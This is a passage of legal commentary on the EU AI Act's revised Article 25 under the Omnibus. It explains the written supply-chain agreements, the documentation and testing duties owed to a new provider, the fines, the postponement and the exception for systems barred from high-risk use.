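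The Omnibus addresses this criticism. Under the revised Article 25(4), the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs in order to comply. Makers of general-purpose models can't avoid this by releasing them under an open-source licence. Under Article 25(2), when a company becomes the new provider by changing someone else's system, the original provider must give it adequate documentation, tell it about known failures and allow it to run tests. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two. Both rules have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest.

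Article 25 doesn't specifically require notice of model updates, so providers, like banks, should ask for it in the written agreement. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate with small customers, but the threat of a fine might persuade them, since it applies to both sides.

The duty to help a new provider doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company that builds a CV-sifting agent despite such a statement would take on all of a provider's duties, with no right under Article 25(2) to the documentation it needs to meet them.
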